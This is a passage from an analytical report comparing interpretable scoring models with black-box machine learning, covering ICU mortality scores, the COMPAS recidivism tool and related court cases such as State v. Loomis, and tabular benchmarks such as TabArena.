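With ten variables, the new score did as well in the other hospitals as SAPS II did with 17. APACHE IVa had the highest AUC, but it beat the 40-variable score by only 0.009. APACHE IVa also requires diagnoses on admission, which MIMIC III lacked, so the researchers couldn't calculate it on that database.

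The older scores did much worse on calibration. In both databases, SAPS II predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred. The score dates from 1993, and survival has probably improved since. GroupFasterRisk's predicted deaths were close to the actual number even in the new hospitals, but it was trained on data from more recent patients.

Poor calibration is often the easiest fault to repair, because a hospital can keep the points and recalculate the table of risks from its own records. Ustun and Rudin warn that this won't fix a score if rounding has damaged its ranking of patients. The hospital would then need new points, which GroupFasterRisk can produce in two hours or less on a laptop. Zhu and colleagues also found that requiring risk to move in a medically sensible direction improved accuracy in the other hospitals.

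The developers of GroupFasterRisk, a program that generates point scores, report that black boxes had little or no advantage over it. Random forests had the highest AUC but used about a million parameters, while GroupFasterRisk used at most 82. AutoScore, another point-score program, produced models of about 100 parameters that predicted substantially worse. An independent test would carry more weight than the developers' own comparisons.

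### Cut-offs, disputed terms and unused scores

CHADS2 gives no points for being 74 and one point for being 75 or 95. A cut-off like this makes the score easy to add up but loses information about age. GroupFasterRisk's 15-variable score uses several steps, with no points up to age 45, then 4, 7, 11 and 13 points, the last for anyone over 80. That fits the data better, but the totals run to over 100 and few people would add them up in their heads. A GAM like the one for pneumonia would replace the steps with a curve, which needs a chart or a computer.

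A readable score can also contain a term that shouldn't be there. One of the first scoring systems, a 1928 model by the criminologist Ernest Burgess for predicting parole violations, gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". In medicine, disputes over such terms are often about formulas that adjust for a patient's race. Anyone who reads the score can see the term and object to it, but leaving it out doesn't guarantee that the score works equally well for everyone, so that has to be tested separately. GroupFasterRisk's 15-variable score doesn't use race, and in eICU its AUC ranged from 0.846 for African American patients to 0.895 for Native Americans, who were less than 1% of the total. In every group, the number of deaths was within 8% of the prediction.

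Simplicity also doesn't ensure that anyone will use a score. Zhu and colleagues know of no intensive-care unit that has adopted the black-box models other researchers built on OASIS's variables, and they blame the difficulty of troubleshooting such models. But they tested their own scores on stored records, not at the bedside. 2HELPS2B takes seconds to add up but requires an EEG and somebody trained to read it. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* notes that continuous EEG remains underused even in developed countries, and applies the score to routine recordings instead. Researchers have also begun to use the score for other purposes. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* examines whether it is linked to slow awakening and death in hospital. The score's published percentages are seizure risks, so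 they wouldn't apply to those outcomes.

### Who chose the measurements

In all these cases, people had done much of the work of choosing variables before the program started. Struck and colleagues gave RiskSLIM 24 candidate variables, selected partly because earlier research linked them to seizures. Zhu and colleagues took their 49 variables from existing intensive-care scores. Those variables came from decades of research into which measurements matter, and a new problem may have no such list.

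Programs can still improve on the experts' selection. Zhu and colleagues used GroupFasterRisk to pick 14 variables from the 49, then trained five other kinds of model on them, including random forests. All five predicted better with these variables than with those from OASIS. This is good evidence that a program can choose well from a list of sensible measurements, but it doesn't show that a program could have drawn up the list.

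Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits the claim in a similar way. Rudin argues that scorecards can match black boxes in many applications with noisy outcomes, where two patients with identical records may fare differently, if a program optimises the scorecards properly. Some of these problems need a slightly more complex model, such as a GAM or a decision tree. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate in recognising objects in images.

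Predicting seizures from an EEG involves both recognising patterns and calculating a risk from them. Certified reviewers looked at hours of brain waves and recorded which named patterns were present, a task closer to recognising objects in a picture than to adding up points. 2HELPS2B only calculates the risk from those patterns. Struck and colleagues compared it with other models that started from the same patterns, but not with a neural network that reads the EEG itself.

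## Is a model opaque because it is complicated or because it is secret?

Any doctor can look up the six lines of 2HELPS2B and add up the points. COMPAS may use a formula that isn't much harder, but the company that sells it keeps the details secret. A secret formula and an incomprehensible neural network are both black boxes in Rudin's sense, but they need different remedies. People can follow a simple formula once it is published, but publishing a network's millions of numbers wouldn't make its calculation understandable, so anyone who wants to follow the calculation needs a different model.

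| | Simple enough to follow | Too complicated to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Published | No remedy needed | A different model |
| Secret | Disclosure | A different model, also published |

An earlier paper, *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016), distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the nature and scale of machine-learning algorithms. Technical illiteracy matters in court, where a defence lawyer who received the COMPAS formula might still need a statistician to explain it.

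In some ways a secret model is harder to study than a complicated one. Outsiders may not know which variables it uses, and Rudin points out that they may not be able to run it on cases of their own. A defendant who has only a printed score therefore can't use LIME or SHAP. Secrecy can also lead to complexity. Competitors could work out a very short formula from its outputs, so a company that wants to keep its formula secret has a reason to make it longer.

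### What COMPAS calculates

Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders and plan their supervision and treatment. Staff fill in 137 items from the person's criminal file and an interview. According to The ALI Adviser, these include whether the person's mother was ever arrested and whether they have trouble paying bills. The program produces scores from 1 to 10 for several kinds of risk and separate ratings of needs such as housing. ProPublica's 2016 investigation *Machine Bias* lists nine states that gave judges such risk assessments at sentencing.

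The company's guide for practitioners prints a formula for the risk of violent reoffending, which amounts to

raw score = − w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational and educational problems + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The last three terms are subscales, which combine answers from the questionnaire. The company doesn't publish the weights or how it calculates the subscales. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, counted nine items in the history of violence subscale, twelve in the vocational subscale and five in the noncompliance subscale, for a total of 26 of the questionnaire's 137 items.

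In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objects to a 2018 article that described COMPAS as using 137 inputs. The company says that the risk assessment uses six and that most of the other items concern needs. It may be counting each subscale as one input, although the printed formula has only five terms. By either count, COMPAS is a short weighted sum, and Rudin concludes that it would be interpretable if the company published it. But the evidence for this comes mainly from the company's own documents, which outsiders can't check in full.

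### Reading the formula from its scores

Rudin and colleagues tested the guide's formula on scores from Broward County. Only the two ages can lower a score in the formula, so people with no earlier arrests and no points on any subscale should have the lowest possible score for their age. Their scores form the bottom edge of a chart of raw scores against age, and that edge should be a straight line if the formula is right. It was instead a curve, which Rudin and colleagues approximated with four straight pieces for the violence score.

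| Age | Fall in raw score per extra year |
|---|---|
| Up to 21.8 | 0.205 |
| 21.8 to 34.6 | 0.070 |
| 34.6 to 48.4 | 0.040 |
| Over 48.4 | 0.025 |

An extra year of age makes about eight times as much difference at 20 as at 60. The method assumes that at most ages the data include somebody with no points on any subscale, but Rudin and colleagues couldn't see any of the answers about jobs and schooling. If nearly every 18-year-old gets points for having no job or qualifications, the lowest scores at 18 include those points, and the effect of age looks steeper than it is.

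Northpointe's reply makes it more plausible that COMPAS scores follow a curve in age. The *Harvard Data Science Review* published the paper in January 2020 and invited commentaries, including one from Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza of Northpointe. They wrote that the guide's description was informal and that "appropriate variable transformations" were beyond its scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) answered in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that the guide prints an equation, which any practitioner or reporter might take literally. They also took the reply as a sign that COMPAS may transform age.

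Jackson and Mendoza also found that Rudin and colleagues had mistakenly counted charges, whereas COMPAS counts arrests. One arrest can lead to several charges. Rudin and colleagues had found surprisingly little connection between the general score and criminal history, and Rudin repeated this finding in the 2019 article. When they grouped the charges into arrests, they saw a somewhat clearer pattern, and they now think cleaner records might reveal how the score uses criminal history. The claim that COMPAS hardly depends on a person's record is therefore doubtful.

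### ProPublica's regression

In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica also tried to work out what COMPAS does, using data on about 10,000 Broward County defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were far more likely than white ones to have been rated a higher risk, while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than black ones to have been rated low risk. ProPublica also fitted a logistic regression that predicted COMPAS scores from race, age, sex and criminal history, among other factors. Race had a large effect, so ProPublica concluded that black defendants got higher scores than white defendants with similar records.

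That regression is a surrogate model, and Rudin and colleagues think its makers drew the wrong conclusion from it. They say it assumed a linear effect of age. A regression that misses the steep part of the age curve predicts scores that are too low for the youngest people. Black defendants in Broward County were younger than white defendants (median age at assessment 27 versus 33), so adding race improves the fit even if COMPAS ignores race.

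To test whether COMPAS depends on race, Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the scores and trained four kinds of model to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. For the general score, the best model's typical error was 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal history are taken into account. But adding race reduced the error in all eight comparisons, by roughly 0.01 each time. This reduction could come from the unseen answers about work and schooling, which they expect to correlate with race.

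The difference in error rates doesn't depend on the regression. But Rudin and colleagues show that a transparent model produces a similar pattern. Their one-line rule predicts arrest for anyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate is about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white ones, though the gap for COMPAS is larger. The rule doesn't settle whether using age is fair, but people can argue about that directly, without first guessing what the model contains.

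In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe rejected the charge of racial bias. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified a mistake in how ProPublica processed the data. Critics could find such problems because ProPublica had published its data and code.

Chouldechova (2020), in *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, questioned how much a readable formula helps. Unrepresentative data can bias a simple model too, and the bias may be no easier to see than in a black box. In two studies, of a health-care algorithm and of software that guesses gender from faces, simple statistics on the outputs were enough to expose unfairness. ProPublica's error rates support Chouldechova's point, since anyone with the scores and outcomes could calculate them without the formula. Rudin and colleagues reply that readable models are useful for other reasons,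 including finding typing errors and giving defendants due process.

### One wrong answer on the form

Arithmetic supports Rudin's concern about typing errors. If staff get each of a form's 130 entries wrong 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that the form has no errors is 0.99¹³⁰, or 27%. About 73% of forms would therefore contain at least one error.

Many of those errors would not change a risk score, because they would be in items that concern only needs. The chance of at least one error in the 26 items that can enter the violence score is 1 − 0.99²⁶, or 23%, and any such error could make the score wrong. For the rule list that uses only age, sex and prior offences, the chance of an error is 3%. The 1% rate is an assumption, and a mistake in one of three inputs is likely to matter more than a mistake in one of 26.

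A simple, public score can go wrong in the same way. Rudin and colleagues describe a Californian case in which somebody incorrectly entered a defendant's criminal history into such a scoring system, making it look much less serious than it was. The court released him before trial, and he murdered a bystander. Publishing the scoring system makes such errors easier to find, because anyone with the defendant's record can repeat the calculation.

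*When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail*, a 2017 New York Times opinion article by Rebecca Wexler, describes how a New York parole board denied Glenn Rodríguez parole in 2016 because of a high COMPAS score, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. He found an error in one of the inputs, but he didn't know how much weight the formula gave it, so he couldn't show that it mattered or persuade anyone to correct it. In 2017, he went back to the board with the same score and had to argue for parole in spite of it. He succeeded and left prison that May.

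Rodríguez had seen the input and knew it was wrong. He didn't know its weight, a single number in what is probably a short sum, so disclosing it would have solved his problem without a new model. Jackson and Mendoza say that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. If so, somebody in the prison system could have worked out how much the correction would change his score, even though Rodríguez could not.

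Errors that make a score too low are harder to notice, since few people complain about a low score. Rudin and colleagues list defendants with long records and low violence scores, including one with 40 prior charges and a score of 1, the lowest possible. They suspect missing or incorrect inputs, because nothing in the guide's formula except age could lower such a score, but they can't confirm this without seeing the calculation.

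### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis challenged the secrecy of COMPAS in court. Wisconsin prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His COMPAS scores, included in his presentence report, were high on all three risk scales. The judge mentioned the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision when ruling out probation, and gave him consecutive sentences that included six years in confinement.

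Loomis argued that his sentence violated his right to due process, partly because he couldn't check the accuracy of a COMPAS score whose calculation was a trade secret. A defense expert testified that the court didn't know how COMPAS compared him with other people, or even whether those people were from Wisconsin.

In July 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*. It reasoned that he could challenge his COMPAS scores and verify the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history printed in the report. He and the judge had also seen the same copy of the report, so the state had not sentenced him on information it withheld only from him. The sentencing judge had said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

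The court did set limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the determinative factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. As Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes, every presentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry a written advisement. It has to state that:

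- the company has kept secret how it weighs factors and calculates scores
- nobody has yet completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population
- some studies have asked whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as high risk
- the tool needs constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change

The model was opaque because its weights were secret, and disclosing them would have solved that, but the court required only a warning. Brandon Garrett, a law professor who also commented on the reanalysis, pointed out that the ruling treats the score as only advice to the judge, who understands it no better than the defence does. A judge who is warned that the weights are secret still doesn't know how far to discount the result.

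The court's reasoning about accuracy is also weak. People can find a wrong entry by checking their answers, but Rodríguez's case shows that finding the error may not be enough. To determine what the score measures, the court relied on Northpointe's practitioner's guide, which describes the score as based largely on criminal history. The company later told Rudin and colleagues that the guide was not a technical document.

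### DNA evidence and trade secrets

The same problem arises with evidence at trial. Wexler describes the case of Billy Ray Johnson, whom a California court sentenced to life without parole for burglaries and sexual assaults that he says he didn't commit. Prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, a program that analyses traces of DNA. Johnson's expert asked for the source code, and his lawyer offered to sign a protective order to keep it confidential. The developer said the code was a trade secret, and the court refused to order disclosure. In 2015, a California appeals court had upheld a trade-secret privilege for the same program in *People v. Chubbs*, and courts elsewhere have since cited that decision.

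This dispute was also about secrecy, but reading the source code of a DNA program takes an expert. Access to the code would have done little for Johnson himself, but it would have let his expert test the evidence against him.

Wexler argues that trade-secret law exists to stop competitors from taking a company's ideas, and that defence lawyers aren't competitors. Civil courts often order companies to disclose trade secrets to the other side under a protective order, and Wexler wants legislatures to allow no more secrecy than that in criminal proceedings. Disclosure on those terms would have helped Loomis and Johnson, but it would do less for independent researchers, who need to publish what they find.

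### Would publication ruin the score?

Companies mainly defend secrecy as a way to recover the cost of development. Rudin and colleagues accept that this is reasonable in principle, since COMPAS took years of work. They reply that simple public models predict reoffending equally well, and that academics will build them without charging the justice system. The next section examines the claim about accuracy. Rudin also suggests paying developers a lump sum and then releasing the model.

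That may cover the cost of building a model, but somebody also has to maintain it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that risk tools need repeated adjustment as populations change, and researchers who publish a rule list have no obligation to update it for every county. A public agency or a paid contractor could maintain it without keeping the formula secret. Northpointe itself seems to have found a way to publish its model and still profit from it. According to Rudin and colleagues in 2020, the company was trying to make the model public under a patent, which would let anyone read the formula but stop competitors from using it.

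Companies also say that people would game a published score. Rudin answers that a score people can game was probably badly designed. If a credit score measures creditworthiness well, people raise it by becoming more creditworthy, and they can learn how from the published formula.

Rudin's reply is convincing for some inputs. A defendant can't change his age or erase his past arrests, so publishing their weights gives him nothing to exploit. But the COMPAS questionnaire also asks how hard it is to find a job above minimum wage, and someone who knew the weight of that question could give the answer that lowers his risk score. Dropping such questions would solve the problem if the score predicts equally well without them. The reply is less persuasive for fraud detection. A thief who learns that a bank checks payments above a certain size can keep stealing by making smaller ones. Even a well-designed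 detector may have to rely on signs that criminals can avoid once they know them.

### Bad air and good ratings

Companies that profit from a black box don't suffer the consequences of its errors. Rudin compares them with the credit-rating agencies that misjudged mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis.

Another of Rudin's examples is BreezoMeter, a company whose machine-learning model supplied air-quality ratings to Google. During the 2018 California wildfires, the model rated the air "good" and ideal for outdoor activities in places where other models showed dangerous pollution and people found ash on their cars. Rudin notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency's free index would have given a reliable result, and doubts that BreezoMeter would have developed its model if required to publish it.

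The BreezoMeter case supports only part of the argument. People noticed the error almost at once because they could see the ash and compare the rating with other ratings. A company whose product fails so visibly also risks losing customers, which gives it some reason to be careful. A wrong prediction about a prisoner is much harder to expose, since a man the board keeps in prison can't show that he would have stayed out of trouble. But because BreezoMeter's model was secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was at fault or had received bad measurements, and therefore whether the company needed a new model or better sensors.

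## Do interpretable models predict less accurately?

Rudin says that simple public models predict as well as the secret scores companies sell. If they didn't, the companies would have a good defence for keeping their scores secret. The wider case for interpretable models needs her claim to hold for most high-stakes problems. Tabular data is the best place to test it, because researchers can compare many models on the same records. On yes-or-no predictions about people, the best interpretable models are usually as accurate as black-box models or only slightly less accurate, but on some other tabular tasks they are much less accurate.

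### Reoffending and loan defaults

Rudin writes that the short rule list for Broward County predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. This is damaging for COMPAS, given its long questionnaire, but weaker evidence about black boxes in general. COMPAS is probably a short weighted sum, so the result shows only that keeping it secret hasn't made it more accurate. For complicated models, Rudin cites other research, including a 2017 study by Zeng, Ustun and Rudin, and concludes that interpretable and standard machine-learning methods seem about equally accurate across many definitions of reoffending and many types of crime.

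No method predicts reoffending very well, though. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compares six models on 40 datasets and lists the COMPAS records among the hardest, with AUCs no higher than 0.8. When so much of the outcome is unpredictable, a complicated model can improve little on a simple one.

Credit is the other standard example. FICO, the major US credit-scoring company, released a dataset for a 2018 competition on explaining black boxes. It has 23 features about people's credit histories, and the task is to predict who will default on a loan. According to Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, the organisers thought that no model could be both interpretable and accurate on this data. Rudin and colleagues tried several kinds of model and tested each on ten portions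 of the data. These are some of their results:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |

Boosted trees are a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The two-layer additive model, which is interpretable, groups related features into sub-scores and then combines them. Its AUC is the highest in the table, but the results varied by about 0.025 between portions of the data, which is more than its lead over the boosted trees. The table therefore shows that complexity didn't help, but not that the interpretable model is better.

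Smaller models did almost as well. A decision tree with seven leaves was about 72% accurate, and a GAM with 11 features had an AUC of 0.790. A computer found the tree in about eight seconds and the GAM in about three.

Rudin and colleagues note that the dataset seems to cover a particularly difficult group of people, all at high risk of default. They argue that if interpretable models succeed here, they should succeed on a much broader range of problems. That inference is doubtful, because if defaults within the group depend heavily on chance, every decent model, simple or complicated, will reach about the same accuracy. A complicated model has more room to outperform a simple one on a dataset whose features determine the outcome more exactly.

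Rudin and colleagues also say that research has established that there is no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data in general, citing papers going back to Holte's in 1993. Larger comparisons now allow a stricter test of this claim, mostly with a model called an explainable boosting machine (EBM).

### Adding pairs to curves

A GAM adds up one curve per feature, so it can't represent cases where the effect of one feature depends on another. A high dose might be dangerous only for patients with weak kidneys, for example. An EBM adds terms for selected pairs, like the GA2M that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia data:

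score = f₁(age) + f₂(dose) + f₃(kidney function) + … + g(dose, kidney function) + …

Training starts with a flat curve for each feature. The program makes a small correction to one feature's curve to reduce the current errors, then moves on to the next feature, and cycles through all of them many times. Each correction involves a single feature, so the result is still a sum of curves. The program then estimates how much a joint table for each pair of features would reduce the remaining errors, and adds tables for the most useful pairs. The finished model is a set of lookup tables, and it makes a prediction by adding the entries that match the patient's values.

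Krishnamoorthy compared EBMs with two popular programs for boosted trees, LightGBM and XGBoost, and with models made of rules or short patterns. The settings for each model came from the training data alone. These are the averages for the 24 datasets that came from real applications:

| Model | AUC | Parts to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.9094 | 3,051 |
| EBM | 0.9080 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | 0.9079 | 1,674 |
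| RuleFit | 0.9003 | 133 |
| IAIML-R | 0.9002 | 140 |

The EBM ranked between the two black boxes, but it had the highest average AUC of all the models tested on 16 artificial datasets designed to test how well models handle combinations of features. Krishnamoorthy developed IAIML, which looks for informative pairs of features, and so had no obvious stake in whether EBMs beat boosted trees.

The last column counts the leaves of the trees, the cells of the EBM's tables, and the rules or patterns of the smaller models. By this count an EBM is no simpler than XGBoost, but the count is a little unfair to the EBM because the units aren't equivalent, as Krishnamoorthy accepts. Hundreds of cells can form one curve that a doctor reads at a glance, while hundreds of leaves scattered over different trees can't be plotted so easily. Still, an EBM is much larger than a rule list that fits on an index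 card. The models with fewer than 150 parts had AUCs about 0.008 lower than the EBM's, so someone who insists on a short model, rather than one read from charts, may get slightly worse predictions.

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They report that an earlier comparison of GAMs, by Kruschel and colleagues, gives strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Their own study includes no black boxes, so it can't show whether there is a trade-off, but it can help in the search for a good interpretable model. On the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a quantity, EBMs did best, along with symbolic regression, which searches for a mathematical formula that fits the data. On the 79 yes-or-no tasks, there was no stable ranking, and a dataset's characteristics were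 little help in predicting which method would do best.

Most high-stakes decisions in this report involve yes-or-no predictions, such as whether someone will be arrested, default on a loan, die or have a seizure. An analyst who gives up on interpretable models after one method predicts less accurately than a black box may have picked the wrong method for the problem. Trying several methods takes time, and Billa and colleagues found that those that search for very compact models take significantly longer to train.

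### How often black boxes win

The strongest evidence for an accuracy gap comes from *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that black-box developers use to compare their own models. Erickson and colleagues manually reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept 51, rejecting the rest as duplicates, artificial problems or otherwise unsuitable. They then trained 16 kinds of model, including explainable boosting machines (EBMs), with up to 201 combinations of settings each.

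They rank the models by Elo, the rating system from chess. A model gains points by beating others on individual datasets, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected share of wins:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

These are some of the ratings. "Tuned and ensembled" means that the program tried many settings and averaged the predictions of the best combinations.

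| Model | Elo |
|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network, tuned and ensembled | 1569 |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1532 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees), default settings | 1432 |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | 1292 |
| EBM, tuned only | 1236 |
| Random forest, tuned and ensembled | 1201 |
| Random forest, default settings | 1000 |
| Linear or logistic regression, tuned and ensembled | 919 |

RealMLP leads the EBM by 277 points, so the EBM should win about 17% of their comparisons. The EBM should beat a default random forest 84% of the time, but it loses even to CatBoost with default settings.

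If the EBM's better rating comes from averaging the predicted probabilities of several EBMs, the combined model is no longer exactly a sum of curves. The rating of 1236 is therefore closer to what a hospital would get from one readable model, although that version also averages over several training runs. That rating implies that the EBM would lose to RealMLP 87% of the time.

Erickson and colleagues seem to have treated EBMs fairly. The developers of EBMs supplied the range of settings to try, and EBM runs could exceed the one-hour training limit, which slightly favoured them. Several members of the TabArena team have developed competing models, but the team published the results for every dataset, so readers can examine the margins.

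### How much they win by

Elo counts wins but not their margins, so a model that wins every comparison by 0.001 gets the same rating as one that wins them all by 0.1. TabArena measures AUC on the 30 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. RealMLP beats the EBM on 23 of them, but the median gap in AUC is only 0.002. For predicting loan defaults, a gap of that size means that RealMLP puts about two more pairs in the right order out of 1,000 random pairs, each with one person who defaulted and one who didn't.

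Only three of the 30 gaps exceed 0.01. The table lists those three at the bottom, below seven tasks from credit, medicine and safety. The last column gives the highest AUC of any single kind of model in the benchmark.

| What the model predicts | EBM | RealMLP | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default on a home-equity credit line | 0.799 | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| Default on a credit card | 0.784 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
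| Serious financial distress of a borrower | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.867 |
| Readmission of diabetes patients | 0.665 | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Diabetes | 0.840 | 0.836 | 0.844 |
| Bankruptcy of Polish companies | 0.964 | 0.963 | 0.981 |
| Dangerous seismic activity in coal mines | 0.767 | 0.766 | 0.783 |
| Faults in software | 0.736 | 0.749 | 0.776 |
| Approval of an employee's access request | 0.842 | 0.864 | 0.883 |
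| Acceptance of a coupon by a driver | 0.807 | 0.849 | 0.852 |

The credit-line data appears to be the FICO dataset again. With more careful tuning and more test data than in the earlier comparison, the EBM and the black boxes predict almost equally well.

The last column is less favourable to interpretable models. Picking the best model for each of the 30 datasets raises the median gap to just under 0.01, and ten gaps exceed 0.01. Choosing the best model after seeing the test results somewhat exaggerates the advantage of black boxes. But an organisation can also try many black boxes, and it will sometimes find one that is clearly better.

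EBMs also do much better than the simplest models. On a dataset about customers leaving a telephone company, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.816, the EBM 0.924 and RealMLP 0.927. The EBM's curves and pairwise interactions closed almost all of the gap between logistic regression and RealMLP, so testing only logistic regression would have greatly overstated how much accuracy interpretable models lose. TabArena includes no rule lists or point scores, so its results don't show how much accuracy those would lose.

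The margins were larger on the 13 datasets where the task was to predict a quantity. RealMLP had a lower error than the EBM on 11 of them, and the EBM's error was typically about 12% higher. It was 75% higher for predicting the noise an aircraft wing makes in a wind tunnel. One likely reason is that physical measurements follow regular laws that can involve three or more features at once, while an EBM only models interactions between pairs. Symbolic regression might do better on such problems, but TabArena doesn't include it. The EBM had the lowest error of any single kind of model on one of the 13 datasets, where the task was to predict people's medical insurance costs.

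On some datasets, including a medical one, the EBM does much worse than other models. The medical task is to sort pregnant women into several levels of health risk, and TabArena scores it by log-loss, which depends on the probability a model gives to the correct answer. The EBM's score of 0.557 corresponds to a typical probability of 57% for the correct level, compared with 65% for RealMLP and 67% for the best model. A clinic would have good reason to want that improvement, or at least to ask whether another interpretable model could match it.

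### When a gap should change the decision

How much an accuracy gap matters depends on how many decisions are made and how serious a mistake is. Suppose a black box gets 0.2% more decisions right than an interpretable model. A bank with a million applications a year would make 2,000 more correct decisions, and might reasonably want them. A judge with 500 bail hearings a year would make one more. The judge has to weigh that one case against the errors that an interpretable model would help people catch, such as a wrong entry on a form.

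AUC summarizes a model's performance across every possible cut-off, but a hospital that can offer follow-up visits only to the 100 patients at highest risk needs to know only how many of those 100 would otherwise be readmitted. Two models with the same AUC can differ on that number, so the hospital should compare them at its own cut-off and on its own patients before choosing one.

For credit-line defaults, a gap of 0.001 or 0.002 is smaller than the variation between test portions, about 0.005, so it would be hard to defend a black box on that basis. But for the Polish bankruptcies, the EBM puts 36 of every 1,000 pairs in the wrong order and the best model 19, so a lender could avoid almost half of the ranking errors by using the best model. There is no general answer for gaps between these sizes. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s accepted a loss of 0.09 for a model they could read,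 and few of the gaps above are even half that size.

High-stakes problems may also be under-represented. Erickson and colleagues left out datasets that raise obvious ethical concerns and datasets that require predictions for new groups or later periods. Hospitals and courts nearly always use a model on cases that come after the ones it was trained on.

### The black boxes of 2026

The best black boxes have improved since then. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a September technical report from Prior Labs, describes a tabular foundation model, which is a large neural network trained in advance, in this case mainly on artificial tables. A user gives it past records and new cases, and it predicts the outcomes of the new cases without fitting a separate model. It has 220 million parameters, and each prediction also depends on the user's records, so it is among the least interpretable tabular models.

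At that time, every method in the top ten of the TabArena leaderboard was either a foundation model or a system that automatically combines many models, so none was interpretable. A version of TabPFN-3.5 that does more computing per prediction came first with a rating of 1910. TabPFN-3.5 itself had 1866, and RealMLP had 1474. The first-place version beat RealMLP on 96% of the test splits.

Elo ratings depend on which models are being compared, and RealMLP's rating fell by 95 points between the two reports. The EBM's 2025 rating of 1292 is therefore not directly comparable with these figures. Prior Labs' tables don't include EBMs, but an EBM that lost most of its comparisons with RealMLP would presumably lose nearly all of its comparisons with TabPFN-3.5.

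The margins matter more, and most of them probably remain small for yes-or-no outcomes. On the credit-line data, an earlier version of TabPFN was already the best model in the 2025 results, but it led the EBM by only 0.002. There isn't much accuracy left to gain if chance determines the rest of the outcome.

The Polish bankruptcies are again an exception. Prior Labs mention in passing that the leading models now reach an AUC above 0.997 on this dataset, compared with the EBM's 0.964 a year earlier. They put fewer than 3 pairs in 1,000 in the wrong order, compared with 36 for the EBM. This appears to be the benchmark's clearest case of a black box doing much better on a consequential prediction. But the result is suspicious, because bankruptcy depends on courts, creditors and accidents, and a model that forecasts it almost perfectly may have found some trace of the outcome in the records.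 A lender would want to know what the model uses before relying on it, and that is difficult to find out from 220 million parameters.

Some ways of reporting progress also make small differences look large. TabArena's "improvability" is the percentage by which the best model's error is lower than a given model's. If a model has an AUC of 0.997 and the best model has 0.998, their errors are 0.003 and 0.002, so the improvability is 33%, although the best model ranks only one more pair in 1,000 correctly. Prior Labs uses this effect to explain why a competitor looks better than its TabPFN-3.5 on that measure.

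Random test splits may also make the new models look better than they are. A second benchmark, BeyondArena, includes tasks where the test cases come from a new group, such as another hospital, or from a later period. Prior Labs report that on those tasks and on very large tables, carefully tuned conventional neural networks still had the best results over the full benchmark, although TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of them on datasets of up to 100,000 rows. The most accurate model on randomly split data may therefore not be the most accurate at a hospital outside its training data.

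### Repairing the data

Each of these benchmarks gives every model the same finished dataset. Rudin objects that in real projects, analysts fit a model, notice something odd, fix the data and fit again, and that these repairs can raise accuracy by more than any change of algorithm.

Rudin's main example is a project to predict electrical failures in New York, where the choice of algorithm made at most a 1% difference. The data included free-text trouble tickets, accounting records of cables going back to the 1890s and results from a new manhole inspection programme. By interpreting their models, the researchers corrected problems in the dataset and discovered that some of their assumptions about where the data came from were false. Their most accurate models were sparse and used meaningful features they had constructed along the way.

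Erickson and colleagues accept part of the objection. They tested models without constructing new features, and they acknowledge that adding such features could improve predictions and change the ranking. Rudin's claim about simple models concerns data that analysts have already prepared, so the low rating of linear models on TabArena's unprepared data doesn't refute it.

But Rudin gives no figure for how much the repairs in New York improved the predictions, and there was no second team for comparison. Analysts with boosted trees and SHAP charts might have spotted the same faults in the data. Anyone can also train a black box on the repaired data, just as other kinds of model in intensive care benefited from the variables GroupFasterRisk picked. The New York project is a good reason to use interpretable models during development, but whether to deploy one still depends on the gap in accuracy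 that remains after the repairs, which was small in New York.

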